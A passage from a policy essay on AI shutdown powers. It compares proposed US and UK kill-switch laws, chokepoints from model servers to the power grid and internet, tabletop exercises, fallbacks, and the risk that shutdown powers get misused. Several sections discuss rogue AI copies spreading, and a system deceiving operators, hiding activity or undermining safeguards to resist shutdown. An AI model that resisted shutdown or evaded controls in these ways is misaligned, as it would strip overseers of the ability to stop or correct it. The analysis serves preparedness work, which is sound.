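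The unpublished June order had even fewer safeguards than the new bill, which would require a defined incident, a proportionate response and a report to Congress. The bill's main weakness on this point is that it would not repeal the export power, so an administration that could not show a covered incident might send another export-control letter instead. Defeating the bill would not remove that power either, just as defeating the 2010 internet bill did not remove an older emergency law.

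A shutdown mechanism can also attract attackers. If a forged command could switch off a model that hospitals relied on, attackers would have a new way to harm those hospitals. Perez therefore recommends that companies verify who sent a command and whether the sender has the authority to give it, using systems that the AI cannot alter.

Critics also doubt that one switch could stop an AI agent. The model may run on its developer's servers while the program that directs it runs on someone else's. Perez identifies six places to intervene, from the model to the power supply, and explains why each would only partly work. If the developer stops the model from producing outputs, other software may still carry out instructions the model has already issued. If a cloud company shuts down the agent's program, someone can start it again elsewhere. Cutting the electricity may destroy records that investigators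 need. None of these steps can recall an email the agent has sent or reverse a payment it has made.

The American bill applies mainly to developers. The Lords amendment goes further, because it covers data centres and would let ministers designate someone to turn systems off directly if an operator did not meet its duties. Neither sets out the order in which systems should be stopped.

Open-weight models are harder still to shut down, because once a developer has published a model's weights, anyone with suitable computers can run a copy and the developer cannot stop them. Under the American bill, the Secretary would have to consider how companies release their weights when updating the bill's definitions, but this does not solve the problem. An earlier Californian bill, which the governor vetoed in 2024, reflected this limit. It would have required developers to be able to shut down the copies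 and variants they controlled, but no others.

Models that run abroad would also be difficult to shut down. In Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), a transcript of the Commons debate, Sobel argued that having data centres in Britain allows the government to regulate them. But shutting down every AI data centre near London would not affect a model running in Virginia. The Lords version could in theory apply to that model's provider, and a company that wanted British customers would have a reason to comply, as OpenAI did when Italy's regulator objected to ChatGPT, but a criminal group using a foreign model would not.

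Britain is also vulnerable to shutdowns it did not order. In the same debate, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science and technology committee, cited the loss of Fable 5 as an example of a foreign government's decision disrupting British users. ITPro reports a similar criticism from industry, that a kill switch does not reduce Britain's reliance on foreign technology.

### Compensation, fallbacks and restarting

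The four main powers differ most in what happens after the order.

| Power | Trigger | Who gives the order | Compensation | Fallback | Restart |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US AI Kill Switch Act (proposed) | A covered incident has occurred | Secretary of Homeland Security | None | Regulators must consider backups when writing the rules | No rule |
| British last-resort powers (proposed) | AI-related compromise with catastrophic risk | Secretary of State | High Court can award it in some cases | No rule | After an incident report and measures to prevent a repeat |
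| EU AI Act | "Necessary and appropriate" | European Commission | None specified | No rule | No rule |
| Texas Senate Bill 6 | Grid emergency | ERCOT, through the utilities | Payment for voluntary cuts only | Customer's own generators | When the shortage ends |

In Sobel's text, the British provision on compensation gives a right to go to the High Court only when the government steps in because it suspects that an operator has broken the rules. A data centre that resisted a shutdown order might therefore have a right to compensation, but one that obeyed at once would have no express right. The Lords version adds a subsection without updating all the cross-references, so it is unclear when the right would apply. Parliament could easily correct this, and would have good reason to, since a company that expects to bear the whole loss has more incentive to delay.

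None of the powers provides compensation for customers who lose service. Those customers would depend on having a fallback, and the American bill comes closest to requiring one. When writing the rules, the Secretary would have to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure and measures such as moving users to a backup system or an earlier version of the model. But the Secretary would not have to require companies to maintain a backup. The older Claude models that stayed online in June 2026 were a fallback because Anthropic happened to be running them.

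The most serious gap in the American bill is that it has no restart rule. A company has 48 hours to ask for reconsideration, which gives it time to argue that the order was a mistake but rarely enough to repair a model. Anthropic took 19 days to get Fable 5 back online for the public. Under the bill, a company that fixed the fault in the third week could still challenge the original order in court, but it would have no formal way to show the Secretary that the danger had passed. The order would also have no expiry date. Perez proposes that every shutdown order give reasons and state what the company must do to resume service and who can certify that it has done so. Each order would expire after a short period unless the government showed again that it was necessary.

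## Where the older cases fit AI and where they do not

A shutdown order works only if somebody can find the AI system and reach whoever controls the computers it runs on. That is fairly easy when one company serves the model itself. It is much harder when hundreds of companies run AI systems across a country, and it may be impossible once copies have spread abroad.

### Three different tasks

| Task | Chokepoint | Who controls it | Closest older case |
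|---|---|---|---|
| Withdraw a model that one company serves | The servers that run the model | The developer and any cloud company it rents from | Grounding one type of aircraft |
| Stop many models or data centres in one country | Data centres, their network connections and their power | Many operators, network companies and utilities | Load shedding |
| Stop copies spread across countries | None that covers every copy | Nobody | The WannaCry attack |

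Governments have already made companies withdraw individual models, and Anthropic took Fable 5 offline within hours of being ordered to. But a developer may not control every copy of a model, even one it has never published. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a Brown University white paper, describes a hypothetical firm that licenses a model, retrains it for cyber operations and runs it on rented computers. The licence restricts what the firm may build, but the developer cannot switch off the retrained model.

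Stopping many data centres would resemble load shedding, except that no control room could order it. ERCOT could call a limited number of utilities, all of which had to obey. Colgan and colleagues conclude that no federal or state official in the United States could currently cut the electricity to an escaped AI system both quickly and lawfully. They rank cutting grid power as the last of six steps, after measures such as shutting down the model or closing the building, because it is the least precise and the most expensive. It also may not work, since backup power kept data centres running in two recent events when they lost their grid connection. If the companies involved refused to act, the government would realistically have to go to court, which takes time.

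Officials would also have to find the buildings where the model is running. Running a model takes far less computing power than training it, so the sites that could run a dangerous model are smaller, more numerous and less visible than those that could have trained it.

WannaCry is the closest precedent for an AI with copies running in many countries. Chatham House recounts that it infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day, and that an independent researcher stopped its spread that evening by buying a domain name. The program checked for that domain and stopped spreading if it found it. Its creators had given it this chokepoint, probably by accident, so plans for switching off AI should not count on a similar one.

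Five differences between AI and the older systems make these tasks harder. Nobody can take back model weights once they are published, harm may spread faster than officials can decide, and the evidence may be technical and disputed. Other services may depend on the model, and a capable system may resist being shut down.

### Copies that nobody can recall

When the FAA grounded the Boeing 737 MAX, it knew how many there were and which airlines had them. No regulator has that information about the copies of an AI model whose weights have been published.

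Open-weight models also weaken the case for withdrawing other models. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) describes exercises with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. The officials played ministers whose government had funded an AI model that criminals were using for cyberattacks. Halfway through, a rival released an equally capable open-weight model with few safeguards, and the ministers lost their leverage. They could still restrict the first model, but criminals could switch to the second.

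How hard it is to stop copies of an AI system depends on where they run. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) think shutting down a system confined to data centres would be fairly straightforward technically. They are unsure that anyone could stop one that had spread widely across personal computers.

### Why nobody could switch off the whole internet

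If copies of an AI were spreading online, one response would be to cut the connections between them. Governments have cut off whole countries this way, and Iran needed to control only two gateways to do it. There is no similarly small set of gateways for the whole world.

Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a paper for the research organisation RAND, asked what the United States could do alone and at short notice against an AI system that had spread worldwide and threatened a catastrophe. Vermeer considered three ways to shut down the internet:

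- The large backbone companies that link the world's networks could all withdraw their routes at once, as Egypt's providers did for one country in 2011. But most of these companies are probably outside the United States, there is no published list of them, and monitoring systems would probably start reversing the changes automatically.
- The government could shut down the root servers, which sit at the top of the directory that turns website names into numerical addresses. Nine of the 12 organisations that run them have their headquarters in the United States. However, other servers keep local copies of the directory, so most lookups would fail only after about a day, and software can use numerical addresses without looking anything up.
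- Engineers could physically disconnect the places where networks meet. There are more than 1,000 of these exchange points and more than 600 undersea cables in use or planned. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and some key groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic, but satellites and private links would carry some of the rest. Disconnecting everything would take thousands of people at hundreds of sites around the world.

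Even a complete internet shutdown would leave the AI system on every machine it had already reached. People would have to find and remove it without using the internet, while banks, traffic control, public safety services and the armed forces coped with the same outage.

Vermeer was not much more hopeful about the alternatives. High-altitude nuclear explosions can damage electronics with an electromagnetic pulse, but covering an area the size of the mainland United States at high strength would take roughly 50 to 100 of them, and other nuclear powers could mistake them for an attack. AI tools designed to find and disable the rogue system seemed more likely to work, but they are speculative and might also escape control. Vermeer concluded that countries should prevent such a crisis and plan a joint response, because the available tools would probably fail.

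The conclusion is bleak partly because Vermeer left out local measures, such as cutting power to particular data centres, and anything requiring lengthy negotiation with other countries. A partial internet shutdown might also give responders more time. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, notes that a shutdown need not be complete to disrupt a rogue system, although the system would probably keep spreading.

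### Harm that spreads faster than officials decide

Suppose an AI agent has taken over 100 computers and doubles that number every hour. It would have 800 after three hours and about 410,000 after 12. Real growth would slow as the agent ran out of vulnerable machines, but an official who spent the nine hours in between seeking approval would still face a far larger problem. The proposed American law gives companies 15 days to report an incident, which would be much too long in this case.

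Grid engineers dealt with this difficulty by letting relays cut the first blocks of customers automatically and leaving larger decisions to people. Gruetzemacher proposes a similar division for AI. If AI systems get out of control by accident, for instance by interacting too quickly for anyone to supervise them, automatic circuit breakers should interrupt them and be easy to reset. Stock exchanges already halt trading this way when prices fall too fast. If a system is deliberately undermining human control, people should authorise each step and keep it in place until they have confirmed the danger is over.

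Gruetzemacher grades the responses by how much they disrupt:

| Class | What officials or companies might do |
|---|---|
| 0 | Monitor more closely, isolate a system or close a single data centre |
| 1 | Shut down groups of data centres, cut networks or disable robots |
| 2 | Shut down power and other critical infrastructure across a wide area |

The damage needed to justify each class of response should be roughly proportional to the damage the response would do. This is close to the cost test, except that under the cost test a response that stops only half the harm needs twice as much expected harm to justify it.

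Automatic triggers make most sense for the smallest responses, because a false alarm that closed one data centre for an hour would do little harm, while one that cut a country's power could kill people. The scheme's weakness is that officials may not know at first whether they face an accident or a system working against them, and Gruetzemacher does not explain how they would tell.

### Evidence that officials cannot check for themselves

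Officials who cannot tell what is attacking them may disagree about what to shut down and whom to ask for help. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of a two-hour RAND exercise in which participants played the US president's senior national security advisers. The exercise began with a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems that had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knew who was responsible. In the second half, set a week later, the participants learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack, were spreading worldwide and had begun taking over factories.

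How the participants wanted to respond to the first attack depended on who they thought was behind it. If it was China, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to prevent Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If it was terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition that might include China. If it was a rogue AI system, they wanted China's immediate help to lock down networks. The United States could hardly mobilise against China and seek its close cooperation at the same time.

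Ben Sliney did not need to know who the hijackers were to order every aircraft to land on 11 September 2001. Participants in the RAND exercise looked for measures that would be equally sensible whoever was to blame. They suggested strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles.

They also wanted to shut down only the riskiest machines, but did not know which those were or whether the government could shut them down selectively. Lacking anything better, they used the Department of Homeland Security's general list of critical sectors. In two runs they discussed what to ask of the public. Some thought civilians might have to destroy dangerous machines, while others feared that vigilantes would wreck equipment the country needed for its recovery.

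Participants asked for:

- faster analysis of AI attacks and who or what had caused them;
- a way to shut down particular machines with the help of the companies that make and run them;
- backup systems for services such as finance, food and health care;
- communications that a rogue AI system could not compromise;
- a back channel to China, set up before any emergency.

These are sensible requests, but the exercise did not test whether any of them would work. Only 17 of the 50 participants were current or former government officials, and the rest were analysts. RAND also wrote the scenario to explore a loss of control, and in the second half it told participants that AI agents were responsible, whereas real officials might never get such a clear answer.

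Shamir and colleagues found a different problem with evidence in the European exercises. The ministers had no independent way to assess the model and relied on what its developer chose to tell them, much as the FAA relied on Boeing. They also debated whether they were in a national crisis, which took time they could have spent responding. Real governments have not settled what counts as a crisis either. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response.

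### A system that resists

People evaded several of the older shutdowns. Some American pilots gave false callsigns, and many Iranians used VPNs. But the aircraft, power lines and phone networks themselves did not resist. A capable AI system might resist by hiding what it was doing, giving its operators false records, or deceiving the people who would order the shutdown.

An AI system's safeguards could fail together. Suppose an operator has four safeguards, each with a 10 per cent chance of failing in an emergency. If they fail independently, all four will fail in only one emergency in 10,000. But Colgan and colleagues warn that an adversarial system could try to make them all fail at once, and the risk would then be much higher.

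Resistance also makes it harder to know when to end a shutdown. In September 2001 police could search aircraft on the ground, but investigators might not find every copy of an AI system. Gruetzemacher argues that officials should remove the system before they lift restrictions, because otherwise it may start again. But someone can always say that a hidden copy might remain, so a government that waited for certainty might never restore service. A shutdown order should therefore state in advance how thorough the search must be.

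In experiments, AI models have deceived people and resisted shutdown, but that does not show that any current model could defeat a determined national response. The possibility of such behavior is a good reason to keep shutdown controls separate from the AI systems they govern, and to check that a system has stopped by means it cannot alter, such as measuring network traffic independently.

### Dependence and fallbacks

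Stopping a model costs more when more people rely on it, so the evidence for stopping it has to be stronger. Suppose, using invented numbers, that criminals might exploit a flaw in an AI model to do $20 billion of damage, and that taking the model offline for five days would prevent half of that.

| Situation | Cost of the stop | Damage it would avert | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model is new and few services depend on it | $100 million | $10 billion | 1% |
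| Hospitals, banks and shops depend on it | $2 billion | $10 billion | 20% |
| They depend on it but have a fallback that does most of the work | $400 million | $10 billion | 4% |
| The fallback shares part of the flaw | $400 million | $4 billion | 10% |
| The fallback is sound, but criminals have copies of the original model | $400 million | $500 million | 80% |

An official who puts the chance of the attack at 10 per cent should stop the model if there is a sound fallback and nobody else has a copy, because the stop would avert $1 billion of damage on average and cost $400 million. Without a fallback, the stop would cost $2 billion, and the official should leave the model running. A fallback therefore makes it reasonable to act on weaker evidence. It helps much less when criminals have their own copies, because most of the damage would happen even if the official stopped the model.

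As a fallback, the developer could keep ready an older, weaker model that it has more reason to trust, and redirect customers' requests to it when the newer model went offline. Customers would have to adapt their instructions to the older model and test them beforehand, and people might need to check its work more closely. For some jobs, such as setting doses of medicine, the safest fallback might not use AI at all.

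This would be expensive to maintain, because the developer would need enough computers for a sudden rush of requests. In this example, it would save $1.6 billion each time there was a five-day stop. If such a stop was likely once in 20 years, the savings would average $80 million a year, so it would be worthwhile even if it cost $50 million a year. But the developer would pay for it while customers got most of the savings, so developers will probably provide too little unless customers or regulators insist.

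Developers cannot provide every fallback. Shutting down networks or power would also disrupt supplies of food and medicine. Gruetzemacher wants governments to prepare for that, partly because leaders will be more willing to order a shutdown if they know the country can survive it.

### What to prepare before an emergency

Barnett and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute want governments to be able to halt dangerous AI development. Their list of emergency measures starts with finding the hardware a rogue system is using. To slow its spread, cloud companies, banks and online job sites could verify their customers' identities. Stock markets, power grids and supply chains could have circuit breakers that stop one AI failure from causing others. The last resort is a wider shutdown, possibly including parts of the electricity grid.

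Finding the hardware matters most, because the other steps against a particular AI system depend on it. Barnett and colleagues think that authorities could already track shipments of AI chips, but that chips with built-in location verification are not yet ready. Both methods take time to set up, so a government that waited for an emergency would probably have to act without them.

Some useful preparation takes far fewer resources. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), a guide for policymakers, lists what somebody must know before ordering a stop: where the incident is coming from, which measure would end it with the least disruption, who controls that measure and how to contact them, and how to check that it worked. A government could compile much of the contact list in advance. Businesses that use AI also need plans, as McEachran (2026) advises in *Preparing for an AI ‘kill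 switch’*.

Somani and colleagues recommend that AI developers hold regular drills. Grid operators rehearse their instructions, but an AI drill should also move some real customers onto the fallback for an hour, because otherwise nobody would learn which services depend on the model without their managers' knowledge.

Countries could also draft agreements before they are ready to sign them. Chatham House cites an American-led plan to gradually reduce the use of hydrofluorocarbon gases, which negotiators had drafted years before governments agreed to it in 2016. China may be open to similar preparation on AI. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) reports that China's top authorities have called for preparation for AI emergencies. It also finds that the country's emergency framework fits well with Western-style safety policies, in which developers test models before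 release and plan their responses in stages.

A draft could settle whom to call and what each country would shut down first, but it would not make either country trust the other's evidence.

### Would an easy switch invite misuse?

The easier an AI system is to shut down, the more tempting it may be to do so for the wrong reasons. A minister could punish a company by taking its model offline, or cut off a service that voters were using to follow an election. Governments that could shut down the internet with a few phone calls have often done so during protests. Participants in two runs of the RAND exercise raised civil rights concerns about putting shutdown switches in many networked products. A fallback could also make misuse easier, because fewer people would have reason to complain.

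Chatham House replies that governments should define the triggers in advance and make emergency powers subject to court limits and strict transparency. This would help, but officials can get round written limits, as Manipur's did by signing one short internet shutdown order after another. A better rule would require an independent court to approve any extension of an AI shutdown before the first order ran out.

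Some companies already have switches for their AI models, as Anthropic did for Fable 5, so refusing to build them would not prevent misuse in those cases. The risk of misuse is a stronger objection to proposals to put remote shutdown controls in every AI chip or personal computer. These controls would give governments a new power over other people's equipment, and criminals or a hostile state might learn to use it too.
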